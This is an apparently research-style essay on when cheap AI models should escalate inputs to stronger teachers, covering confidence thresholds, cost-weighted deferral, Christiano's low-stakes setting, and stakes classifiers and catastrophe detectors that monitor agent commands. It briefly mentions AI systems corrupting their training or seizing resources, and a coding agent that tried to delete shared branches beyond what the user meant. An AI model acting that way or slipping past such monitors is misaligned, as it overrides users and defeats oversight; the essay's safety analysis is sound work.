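# Recognizing high-stakes inputs when a model is confident rather than uncertain

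## Two reasons to escalate: hard inputs and high-stakes inputs

Many AI services use a cheap, fast model to answer most requests and pass the rest to a slower, more capable one. The savings can be large. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared models that grade other models' answers and found that a small one called JEV cost 277 times less than OpenAI's GPT-6 and responded about 13 times faster.

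The cheap model in such a pair is the *student*, because its developers train it to imitate the more capable system, the *teacher*. The teacher may be a larger model, a human, or a human with AI help. *Escalation* means passing an input to the teacher instead of acting on the student's answer.

A student usually escalates when it is unsure, which is sensible for hard inputs but misses those where it is confident, possibly wrong, and a mistake would be catastrophic. Proposals for catching these inputs all start from the observation that difficulty and stakes are different properties of an input. They include weighing confidence against the harm an error would cause, having a model that needs little compute flag high stakes directly, training a catastrophe detector against an adversary, and asking about anything unfamiliar while keeping decisions reversible.

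### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification as one way to obtain a teacher for tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided.

The procedure starts with a human expert H and a model X. Suppose H wants to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H breaks the question into smaller ones, X answers each of them, and H assembles a final answer from the pieces. The combination of H and several calls to X is the amplified system, written Amplify^H(X). It is slower than X alone and a little better. Developers then train X to predict the amplified system's final answer without the intermediate steps, which is called *distillation*. The new X is stronger, so H working with it is stronger too, and the cycle repeats.

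At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. X first learns the simple answers that H can give alone, then the slightly harder ones that H can build from simple ones, and so on. If all goes well, the result is a fast model that approximates what an enormous team of copies of H would have said. Programs that play Go and chess improve in a similar loop, in which a fast network learns from a slow search over moves. In those programs the rules of the game determine who won, but amplification has no standard other than how H chooses to split questions and combine answers.

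Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hard-coded algorithm stood in for the human. Amplification learned the tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The experiments do not show whether people can break messy real questions into simpler ones.

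Escalation is expensive because every answer from the amplified system takes several calls to X plus H's time. Daniel Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at the research group Redwood Research, told Filan in *17*, an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, that even a perfect overseer is probably too expensive to consult on everything once a system is in use, so the trained model has to be right every time, or very close to it. Letting the student call the teacher on selected inputs relaxes that requirement, but only if the right inputs are selected.

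### Escalating when the student is unsure

A student's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. This is easy to read off from a model that picks among labels. JEV, for example, returns a probability for every label, and the largest one is its confidence. *Calibration* is how closely a student's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated student is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time.

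For a threshold rule to work, wrong answers must usually have lower confidence than right ones, but the confidence need not be calibrated. Otherwise, the rule is no better than escalating at random. *System Switch* (2026) measured what happens when a fast game-playing model passes its least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. Choosing decisions by confidence beat choosing them at random only for the fast models whose confidence was informative, and these did not include the two most accurate models without task-specific training.

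When the confidence is informative, the rule works well. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system for agents that act step by step in text-based household tasks and grid mazes. At step t, a small model proposes an action, and the system computes an uncertainty score u[t] from the probabilities the model gave to the action's tokens (word fragments). The most successful score was the average negative log-probability per token. If u[t] exceeds a threshold τ, a large model takes the step instead. The team set τ on 100 practice episodes so that the large model would be called about five times per episode. On the household tasks, escalating about 15% of steps matched the success rate of using the large model for every step.

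The motivation for *ReDAct* is that a single wrong action, such as stepping onto a lava tile, can ruin a whole episode. Yet its rule only compares u[t] with τ, which is set from a budget of calls, and does not consider how much harm an action could do. If the small model confidently proposes stepping onto lava, the step goes ahead.

In the grading study, a system that accepts JEV's verdict when its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise escalates to GPT-6 would leave 3,744 of 4,850 judgments with JEV. On those, the two models are about equally accurate (94.7% against 94.4%). On the 1,106 escalated judgments, GPT-6 leads by 7 points. This is a good way to raise average accuracy, since the system spends money on GPT-6 where it improves the results.

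But some of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Judging one call at a time with confidence of 0.9 or more, JEV erred on 24 of 1,155 comparisons from one benchmark and on 9 of 138 from a harder one. These confident errors made up 21% and 12% of its errors on the two sets, and a threshold of 0.9 escalates none of them. They are also more common when the input is misleading. The error rate at high confidence was 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborately written, and 7.9% where the worse answer was. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) worked out when a junior model should hand over to a senior one partway through an answer, and also concluded from theory that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness and that confident errors are what limit such a system.

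JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 judgments where JEV's confidence was a full 1. Some of the apparent errors may be faulty labels. Still, escalation corrects a confident mistake only if the teacher doesn't make the same one, so for high-stakes inputs the right teacher may be a person or a much longer investigation rather than the next model up.

### Difficulty and stakes

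The difficulty of an input concerns how likely an error is. The *stakes* of an input are how much harm the worst plausible error on it would do, whatever the chance of that error. The two vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Suggesting another word for "happy" in a birthday card | Copying an account number into the transfer of a house deposit |
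| **Hard** | Guessing who wrote an unsigned poem for a pub quiz | Deciding whether to operate on the basis of an ambiguous scan |

A rule based on confidence distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. It sends the poem to the expensive teacher even though a wrong guess would harm nobody. It rightly sends the scan to the teacher too, but only because the scan happens to be hard. The bank transfer stays with the student because the student is confident, despite the high stakes.

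Copying the digits of an account number is easy, and the student will nearly always do it correctly. Suppose its confidence is 99.9% and that this figure is exactly right. Over a million transfers, about a thousand deposits go to the wrong account, and a threshold of 90% escalates none of them. Better calibration cannot help, because the student is already perfectly calibrated. Raising the threshold to 99.95% would escalate the transfers, but it would also escalate almost every birthday card, leaving little reason to have a student.

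The same cell of the table also includes inputs that only look easy. For example, a fraudster may have altered the account number in the seller's email. The number is as easy to copy as before and the student's confidence is just as high, but the correct action is to telephone the seller. The confidence score does not distinguish an easy input from a hard one that the student has misread.

### When no single decision matters much

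Missing the high-stakes cell would be tolerable if no inputs fell into it. Paul Christiano, the first author of the amplification paper, made that condition precise with his low-stakes setting. Ziegler credits him with splitting the problem of making advanced AI safe into two difficulties: people find it hard to judge whether an AI system's output is good, and some single outputs can do irreparable damage. The low-stakes setting removes the second difficulty so that researchers can work on the first alone.

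A setting is *low-stakes* if no small set of decisions matters much, so we only care about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single decision can do catastrophic, irreversible harm.

Formally, an AI system receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at time t and then behaves as an aligned model would (one that does what its overseers want) at every later step. Let ρ be a bound on how far U[t](y) and U[t](y′) can differ for any two outputs y and y′. Because U assumes aligned behavior after time t, ρ bounds the harm from a single output that later good behavior could not undo. ρ is tiny if the worst an output can do is misspell a birthday card, but not if an output can send a deposit to a thief.

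Retraining also takes time. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, such that developers can train on all data up to time t before the system has to make decision t + k. The low-stakes goal is then to achieve a total utility within

O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned model would have achieved. The O means "up to a constant factor".

To argue that ordinary training can reach this goal, we take k = 1 and compare the actual outputs y[t] with the outputs y*[t] of an aligned model of similar ability. The total loss is U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]), which is the value of acting well from the start minus the value the system obtained. Acting as the system did at time t and well from then on is the same as acting well from time t + 1, so U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y*[t+1]). The total loss is therefore the sum of the losses from each decision, U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), none of which exceeds ρ.

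The sum could grow in proportion to T without any learning, but learning slows its growth. When the training problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no local minima above the lowest point), gradient descent on a stream of incoming data provably has a total loss at most on the order of √T higher than that of the best fixed model. Training a neural network is not convex, so for real systems Christiano relies on the heuristic that if gradient descent falls short of the optimum, it should do so about equally for aligned and unaligned models. He also assumes for the argument that developers can compute U[t], which they cannot do in practice.

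When a new kind of input appears, the student may handle it badly for a while. Those mistakes enter the training data, and some k decisions later the retrained student does better. The total harm is roughly the number of bad decisions before retraining times the harm of each. If ρ is small, it is enough to notice the new kind of input afterwards rather than foresee it.

Suppose, for example, that each decision is worth at most one unit (ρ = 1), retraining lags by k = 1,000 decisions, and the system makes T = 100 million decisions with a total value of 100 million. The square root of T is 10,000, so the bound, ignoring constants, is 1 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million, a tenth of the total value. This ratio falls as the system runs longer. At 10 billion decisions, with the total value growing in proportion, the bound is 100 million, or one percent of the total.

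Now suppose one decision can destroy everything, so that ρ = 100 million. The bound becomes a million billion, ten million times more than there is to lose, so it guarantees nothing. With this delay and this number of decisions, the guarantee is already gone at ρ = 10, where the bound equals the whole 100 million. Retraining then offers no protection, because the correction arrives after the loss, though an empty bound does not prove that disaster will follow.

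Whether stakes are low depends on the surroundings as much as on the task. For example, stakes are low only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training process or seize resources from people. Safeguards that slow down every large change can help prevent both. Christiano cautions that even if every big change had to happen in small steps over thousands of days, AI systems could still do enormous harm through steps that people did not understand. The situation would deteriorate gradually, with no single decision that an escalation rule could have caught.

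### Why imitation neglects rare, costly inputs

In a high-stakes setting, the student has to be right the first time, so its training must have covered the dangerous input. Distillation is poorly suited to this. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes the usual objective as minimizing the average gap between the teacher's and student's outputs on inputs drawn from the training distribution.

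Suppose that one input in a million is high-stakes, and measure the gap on a scale from 0 to 1. A student that gets every one of those inputs completely wrong adds only 0.000001 to its average gap. Narrowing the gap on ordinary inputs by 0.00001 lowers the average by about ten times as much. The average doesn't take into account that errors on the rare inputs do more harm. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the general point that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare events that cause great harm.

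Older work on image recognition shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy for some groups falls. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared a network trained on correct labels with one of the same design trained by distillation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6. The team traced the losses to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong, an error the student inherited and sometimes amplified. On a smaller collection with 100 classes, both the average and the worst class improved. When the team made most of those classes rare, the average still rose but the worst class lost 1.5 points. In a version with ten classes, even the worst class gained. These classes were hard for the networks, but mistakes on them would not have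 harmed anyone.

Rare *behavior* can also be slow to transfer, for a separate reason. In a common form of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. With the usual "reverse-KL" grading, the push on a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated the initial push toward the teacher for a decision that the teacher makes 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time. It is about 0.008 with reverse-KL grading and 0.4 with "forward-KL" grading, which trains the student toward the teacher's own choices.

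To test this, they trained teachers from four model families to end a list one item early in about a fifth of outputs. After 42 training steps, this habit had increased by 13 to 23 points in students under forward-KL grading and by less than 0.05 points in students under reverse-KL grading. Students in some longer runs did acquire it, so reverse-KL grading delays the transfer rather than preventing it. The delay was welcome here because the planted habit was a mistake. The same arithmetic would presumably also slow the transfer of a useful habit, such as stopping to telephone the seller, but the experiment did not test this.

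Distillation can also damage the signal that a confidence rule relies on. Wang collects evidence that a student model can keep its teacher's headline score yet become less well calibrated, or less likely to abstain and refer a case onward. A developer who checks only the score will miss these changes.

Christiano and colleagues observed that the distribution of training questions determines how a model allocates its capacity, and that designers must therefore choose it carefully. A developer could change the average by adding high-stakes inputs to the training set until they carry enough weight, but would first have to pick them out from among millions of harmless ones with little computation. A student has to do the same before it can escalate for stakes.

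## First view: weigh confidence against the cost of an error

On the first view, a student needs no separate mechanism for recognizing high-stakes inputs. It already estimates how likely it is to be wrong. If it multiplies that chance by the cost of being wrong, it can escalate whenever the result exceeds the cost of asking the teacher. Write p for the student's confidence, L for the cost of an error on this particular input, and E for the cost of escalating. With a teacher that is always right, the student should escalate when

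(1 − p) × L > E.

This approach catches the bank transfer that a confidence threshold misses. Suppose the house deposit is $50,000, a phone call to the seller costs $10 in staff time, and the student is 99.9% sure of the account number. Going ahead without the call loses $50 on average (0.1% of $50,000), which is more than the call costs, so the student should escalate. If a badly chosen synonym in a birthday card does only a cent's worth of harm, the student can choose the word without escalating, even when it is guessing.

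The product rule escalates only when doing so saves more on average than it costs. If the three numbers are right, no other rule that uses them has a lower expected cost. A rule based on stakes alone would escalate every large transfer, including a repeat of last month's payment to the same account, where an error may be very unlikely.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

Formal study of the rule began with Chow in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). Chow considered classifiers with a *reject option*, which lets them decline to label an input, and returned to the best way of using it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the simplest version, every error costs 1 and every rejection costs a fixed amount c. If the classifier's confidence in its label is p, labeling the input costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier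 should reject when p is below 1 − c. If a rejection costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 90%. An ordinary confidence threshold is therefore Chow's rule, which assigns the same cost to every error.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) lets the cost of an error vary. A classifier should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though something unlikely were true. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which counts as a loss of $20, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud.

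Suppose a payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If the payment is $100, the bank loses $3.10 on average by approving it and $18 by refusing it, so it should approve. If the payment is $10,000, the bank loses $310 on average by approving it and still $18 by refusing it, so it should refuse, even though the payment is 95% likely to be legitimate.

Elkan recommended estimating probabilities from the unmodified training data and applying the costs only afterwards. In a student-teacher setup, a developer can therefore change the cost assigned to an error without retraining the student.

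When a student escalates, whoever answers instead may also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) account for this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their system trains a classifier together with a "rejector", which routes each input to the classifier or the expert. The cost of the classifier's answer and the cost of calling the expert may both depend on the input. If all errors cost the same and calling the expert is free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version that adds a fixed cost for each consultation.

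With a teacher that is right with probability q, keeping the input costs (1 − p)L on average and escalating costs E + (1 − q)L. The student should therefore escalate when

p < q − E/L.

Shaikh derived the same threshold for a junior model that has finished its answer. The threshold never rises above q, however large L becomes. If the teacher is right 99% of the time, a student that is 99.9% sure should therefore never escalate, even when an error would be catastrophic. That is correct if both figures hold for the particular input. But q is usually an average over many inputs, and the teacher may have a large advantage on some of them, such as being able to phone the seller.

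*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines when the student's confidence alone is enough to decide whether to defer to the teacher. If all errors are equally serious, it is enough when the teacher's error rate is the same on every input. It can fail if the teacher is a specialist, if some labels are wrong, or if the inputs change after training. To address these failures, Jitkrittum and colleagues train another small model to predict how much more likely the teacher is than the student to be right.

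### Two thresholds for answering

Benchmarks often award points instead of charging costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a model 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which happens when

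p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The model should answer if it is at least 50% sure when λ = 1, 90% sure when λ = 9, and 99% sure when λ = 99.

This formula uses one penalty for all questions and makes abstaining free. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own error cost L and charge a price C for refusing a question that has an answer. The model should now answer when

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C.

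Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) ≥ L − C, and so

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

Setting C to zero gives the first threshold again. With C = 2, the value Lei and colleagues mainly use, a model should always answer a question with L = 2, since a refusal carries the same penalty as an error. It should be at least 50% sure before answering if L = 5, and 99% sure if L = 299.

Compared with a right answer, a needless refusal loses 1 + C points and an error loses 1 + L. Both thresholds equal 1 minus the ratio of the first loss to the second. The same formula applies to escalation to a perfect teacher. The user still gets the right answer, so escalating loses only E. If L now measures the full loss from an error compared with a right answer, the threshold is 1 − E/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimizes the expected loss when confidence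 is perfectly calibrated.

### Keeping or escalating

Take an escalation cost of 1 and a perfect teacher, and compare three inputs:

| Student's confidence | Cost of an error | Expected loss if the student keeps it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.4 | Keep |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.01 | Keep |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Escalate |

A 90% confidence threshold would escalate the input in the top row and keep the other two. It would incur a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4, and accept an expected loss of 1,000 to avoid a loss of 1. The product rule avoids both mistakes, at least when its numbers are right.

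### The extreme tail of calibration

If an error has a cost of 1,000,000, the student can keep the input only if the chance of error is below one in a million. The decision depends on whether a reported confidence of 99.9999% is accurate or should be 99.9%. A rule that multiplies the probability of error by its cost requires accurate probabilities, not just the right ranking of inputs.

Usual measures of calibration hardly register the difference because they average the gap between confidence and accuracy. Here that gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the true expected loss is 1,000 instead of 1. Shaikh proved that, at the loss-based threshold, the extra loss from miscalibration is at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. A gap of 0.001 is therefore harmless if L is 1, but allows up to 1,000 in extra loss per decision if L is 1,000,000.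 At that L, only a gap below one in a million guarantees that the extra loss is smaller than the loss from one escalation.

Measured confidence can fall far short of this. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple runs on its devices and makes available to app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and 67.9% of its answers were confident and wrong. Right answers did not tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so adjusting the threshold could not have separated them. Asking the same question several times and abstaining when the answers disagreed worked much better, cutting confident answers to questions with false premises from 75% to 3%. However, each extra sample increases the compute the student uses.

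Some larger models are much better calibrated. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched its accuracy almost perfectly on average, and its most confident predictions were right 98.3% of the time. This accuracy is high enough to keep an input where an error costs 50, but where an error costs 1,000,000, the 1.7% error rate is 17,000 times too high.

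Calibration can also vary with the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from prediction markets, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated. It was right on only 70% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence, though there were just 20 of these.

Newer models may do better, but ordinary test sets could not show accuracy at the level the rule needs. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that correcting grading mistakes raised the measured accuracy of two models by three and four percentage points. For example, the answer key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, so a model that correctly answered eight was marked wrong. Such mistakes make confident right answers look like confident errors. Three points is 30,000 answers in a million, which would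 hide a true error rate of one in a million. Even with perfect labels, a developer would need an enormous number of trials to verify such a rate.

The mistakes also tend toward overconfidence, so they don't cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated eight models' implicit confidence in their own accuracy and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An overconfident student keeps inputs that it should escalate. In a simulation, Shaikh gave the signals of success to some cases where the junior model would fail. When this affected 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases escalated fell from 47% to 37% even though the system needed more help.

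*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes can do better. A developer could similarly correct for some of these errors by requiring more confidence on kinds of input where the student has proved unreliable. This works only for kinds of input that have already produced enough errors to measure.

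Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that perfect calibration at each step is not enough for agents that act over many steps. Suppose each of ten steps has a 1% chance of a fatal error. The whole run fails 1% of the time if the errors always occur together, and 10% of the time if they never do. The expected loss differs by a factor of ten, even though the confidence at each step is the same.

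A defender of the rule can answer that the student shouldn't use a confidence it cannot justify. If testing supports nothing above 99.9%, the developer can cap p there. This is sensible, but with an escalation cost of 1, every input whose error cost L is above 1,000 then goes to the teacher. The decision for those inputs depends entirely on L, and the student's confidence only helps to sort inputs with a lower L.

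### Where the cost comes from

The cost of escalating is usually easier to estimate than the harm of an error. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of human review by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. There is no similar calculation for the harm of a wrong answer to a medical or legal question.

Lei and colleagues had to construct these costs for 15,000 questions. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked which would have the worst consequences if the answerer failed, and which the least serious. A statistical model turned the choices into a score for each question, and a formula turned the scores into costs. On 1,500 questions, the resulting order agreed fairly well with one based on the judgments of 25 people, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the product rule depends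 on how much worse one error is than another, as well as on which is worse, since an error that costs 1,000 and one that costs 1,000,000 can require different decisions. The size of these differences depends partly on the formula that converts scores into costs.

A deployed student would have to do this for one new input at a time. Lei and colleagues got inconsistent results when they asked models to consider the risk of each question before answering. Past cases are also an imperfect guide. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) warns that examples with known costs are not representative of all examples, and that costs and probabilities are generally not independent.

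The student's *mistakes* about costs and probabilities may not be independent either, which is a more serious problem for the first view. In the earlier example, a fraudster has altered the seller's account number in an email. Suppose the true chance that the payment goes to the wrong person is 90%, the loss would be 50,000, and escalating costs 1. The student mistakes the email for a routine request to pay a small bill, so it estimates the chance of error at 0.1% and the cost at 10. It therefore calculates an expected loss of 0.01 instead of 45,000 and keeps the input.

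The student would have escalated if either number had been right. With the true cost and the wrong probability, the expected loss is 50. With the true probability and the wrong cost, it is 9. Both are well above 1. Multiplying two estimates therefore gives some protection, as long as their errors are independent. If each estimate is badly wrong on one input in a hundred, both are then badly wrong on one in ten thousand. If both come from the same reading of the email, both may be wrong on as many as one in a hundred.

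The natural reply is to take the cost from a source that doesn't depend on how the student interprets the request, which removes the shared mistake. Elkan's bank bases it on the amount of the payment. A hospital could keep a table that assigns a high cost to any change to a prescription, and a software company could do the same for any command that deletes data. Wang and colleagues' results support using an outside rule to combine a known penalty with a model's stated confidence. Such a rule improved scores on hard questions where the models themselves hardly responded to higher penalties.

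This is probably the best form of the first view, and it may be all a developer needs when the high-stakes actions are few and easy to list. It is much weaker for a general assistant that receives free text. A question about the maximum dose of a drug may come from a student revising for an exam or from a nurse about to give an injection, and a table indexed by topic assigns the same severity to an error in both cases. A table also omits harms its writers didn't foresee.

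### Setting a maximum miss rate instead of a price

Some harms are hard to quantify exactly, even when everyone can recognize them. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where mistakes cause anxiety and pain. In such cases, statisticians can use the *Neyman–Pearson* approach, which limits one kind of error and makes the other as rare as possible within that limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) distinguishes this from the cost-sensitive approach, which minimizes a weighted sum of both kinds of error.

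For escalation, the limit would apply to the *miss rate*, the share of high-stakes cases that the system fails to flag. A hospital might require that the student miss at most one in a thousand dangerous prescriptions, and then escalate as few harmless ones as it can, without having to assign a numerical value to a death.

A cap on errors still implies a penalty for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of setting up a classifier that can abstain: assigning a penalty to abstaining, capping the average loss on the inputs it keeps, and requiring it to keep a certain share of inputs. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which abstains when the expected loss on an input is above a threshold. If meeting a cap means escalating whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1%, the developer is treating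 an error as 1,000 times as bad as an escalation. Even so, people may find it easier to agree on a tolerable rate of misses than on that ratio.

A cap can also fail in practice. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* notes that even if a classifier's estimates converge on the best possible rule, it cannot guarantee that it stays within the cap with a finite sample. Intuitively, the best rule uses the whole allowance, so a small estimation error can push the miss rate over the cap. A careful developer would aim for a rate below the real limit and accept more needless escalations. Measuring the rate also requires examples of high-stakes inputs, so someone must first decide which inputs those are.

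## Second view: let a cheap model flag high-stakes inputs

In the second view, a model that takes little compute makes that decision. This *stakes classifier* predicts from the input alone whether an error would have severe consequences. If so, the system escalates, regardless of the student's confidence. The classifier can be a separate small model, or the student can answer an extra question about each input.

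OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a rule of this kind. When the system detects signs of acute distress, it passes the conversation to a slower reasoning model, regardless of which model the user chose.

### Why stakes may be easier to recognize than answers

Suppose a nurse asks how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms. The student needs to know the right dose per kilogram, the maximum, and any adjustment for the child's other illnesses to answer, but it only has to detect that the question is about a dose to escalate it, which takes almost no pharmacology. Escalating also doesn't require the two numbers in the product rule.

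The two kinds of mistake also differ greatly in the harm they do. If the classifier flags a harmless question, it takes some of the teacher's time, but the user still gets a good answer. If it misses a dangerous one, a child may get ten times the right dose. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for flagging. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly et al., 2026) points out that medical protocols for strokes, sepsis and heart attacks deliberately accept false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies.

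Their experiment shows that a system's threshold for flagging a case strongly affects how many emergencies it catches. They gave language models 576 written patient cases, 64 of them emergencies, and asked for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. The models ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Yet in an earlier test on the same cases, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that reportedly ran on one of these models, caught only 48% of the emergencies. It also flagged about 10% of the non-emergencies, which is its *false-alarm rate*. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to an unstated preference for avoiding needless referrals, but the model's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate.

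This only partly supports the second view. Judging urgency takes some of the expertise needed for a diagnosis, and most of the models were large and reasoned at length. When the team added textbook emergencies and cases on which doctors had been unsure, the ranking figure fell to between 88% and 94%.

### Judging the input or the proposed output

A *catastrophe detector* judges whether a proposed output for a given input would be catastrophic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the commands of a programming agent. Before the agent runs a command that is not on a list of safe ones, the detector reads the user's messages and the agent's commands to decide whether to block the pending command.

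In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work in a code repository. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A stakes classifier would have received only the request to tidy up as input, while a detector also receives the attempted deletion.

The nurse's question, by contrast, is easier for the stakes classifier than for the detector. If the student proposes 50 milligrams when the right dose is 5, the detector needs a rough estimate of the right dose to catch the error, while the stakes classifier can flag the question without one. The fraudulent house deposit is even harder for a detector, because the proposed payment matches the seller's email exactly. A stakes classifier that flags every large transfer sends it to someone who can phone the seller.

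A detector can let through a safe output on a high-stakes input, such as advice to call an ambulance, so it can escalate less often. But it has to wait for the student's output, and it can still misjudge that output. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user.

### Where high stakes come from

Some inputs are high-stakes because of their subject matter, such as drug doses or suicide. The wording usually reveals the subject, so this is the easiest source of high stakes for a cheap classifier to recognize. But the classifier may judge an input only by its apparent subject. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested language models at five points in conversations between nurses and emergency patients. Evidence beyond the patient's opening complaint did not improve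 the models' judgments of urgency. Such a model would poorly serve a patient who starts with a sore ankle and later mentions chest pain.

Other inputs are high-stakes because the student's action is irreversible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an error that would be a correctable misstatement from a chatbot can cause a permanent change when an agent with tools makes it. A lookup table can catch many of these cases with almost no computation. In the agent system that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires a person's approval, scrolling a page never does, and a language model judges the "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button.

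The type of action does not always determine whether someone can undo it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because people may have read it. They drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level reversibility scale. When one of them re-rated 148 of the tools with AI help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 moved to a less reversible level.

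Stakes are hardest to recognize when they depend on facts about use that the input may not show. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected three leading models' answers to questions about health and money, and had another model rate their safety from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when the judge had no information about the user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it also read a profile of a highly vulnerable user. Adding details that users said they would disclose, or that professionals considered most relevant, did not close the gap. The exact scores depend on the judge, but any classifier will have this difficulty when relevant facts are missing from its input.

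A developer can supply some of the missing facts. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next, where a request might otherwise look ordinary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that its detector now checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent uploads code, because a routine command can leak code if the repository is public. A bank could similarly tell its classifier whether the seller's account number has changed. This works when the relevant fact is stored on a computer, but often nobody has recorded what a person intends to do with an answer.

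### Dangerous inputs that look routine

Suppose someone who takes phenelzine, an antidepressant, asks for ideas for a cheese board. Phenelzine and aged cheese together can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A student that has learned this can warn the user without help, but one that hasn't will treat the request as a question about snacks, and so will a classifier with the same gap. Here, recognizing the stakes takes the same knowledge as answering well, so the second view loses its main advantage.

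Flagging generously can still help. A crude rule that escalates every message naming a prescription drug would catch the cheese board example, along with many harmless messages. It would also have caught a case in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), in which a patient with chest tightness and poor sleep asked whether the cause was anxiety and mentioned taking metoprolol for heart disease. The model's reply described the symptoms as very consistent with anxiety and advised emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared. Clinicians judged that it should have given immediate guidance on how urgently to seek care. Although the model had detected the heart disease, it did not act on it. The rule would have escalated the message because it named metoprolol.

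Such rules work only if the dangerous inputs share a visible feature. If the person had asked about the cheese board without mentioning phenelzine, only a rule that escalated questions about cheese could have flagged the message.

### The problem returns one level up

A stakes classifier can also be confidently wrong. A system that escalates only the inputs the classifier flags depends on the classifier just as the original system depended on the student. A second classifier to check the first would have the same weakness.

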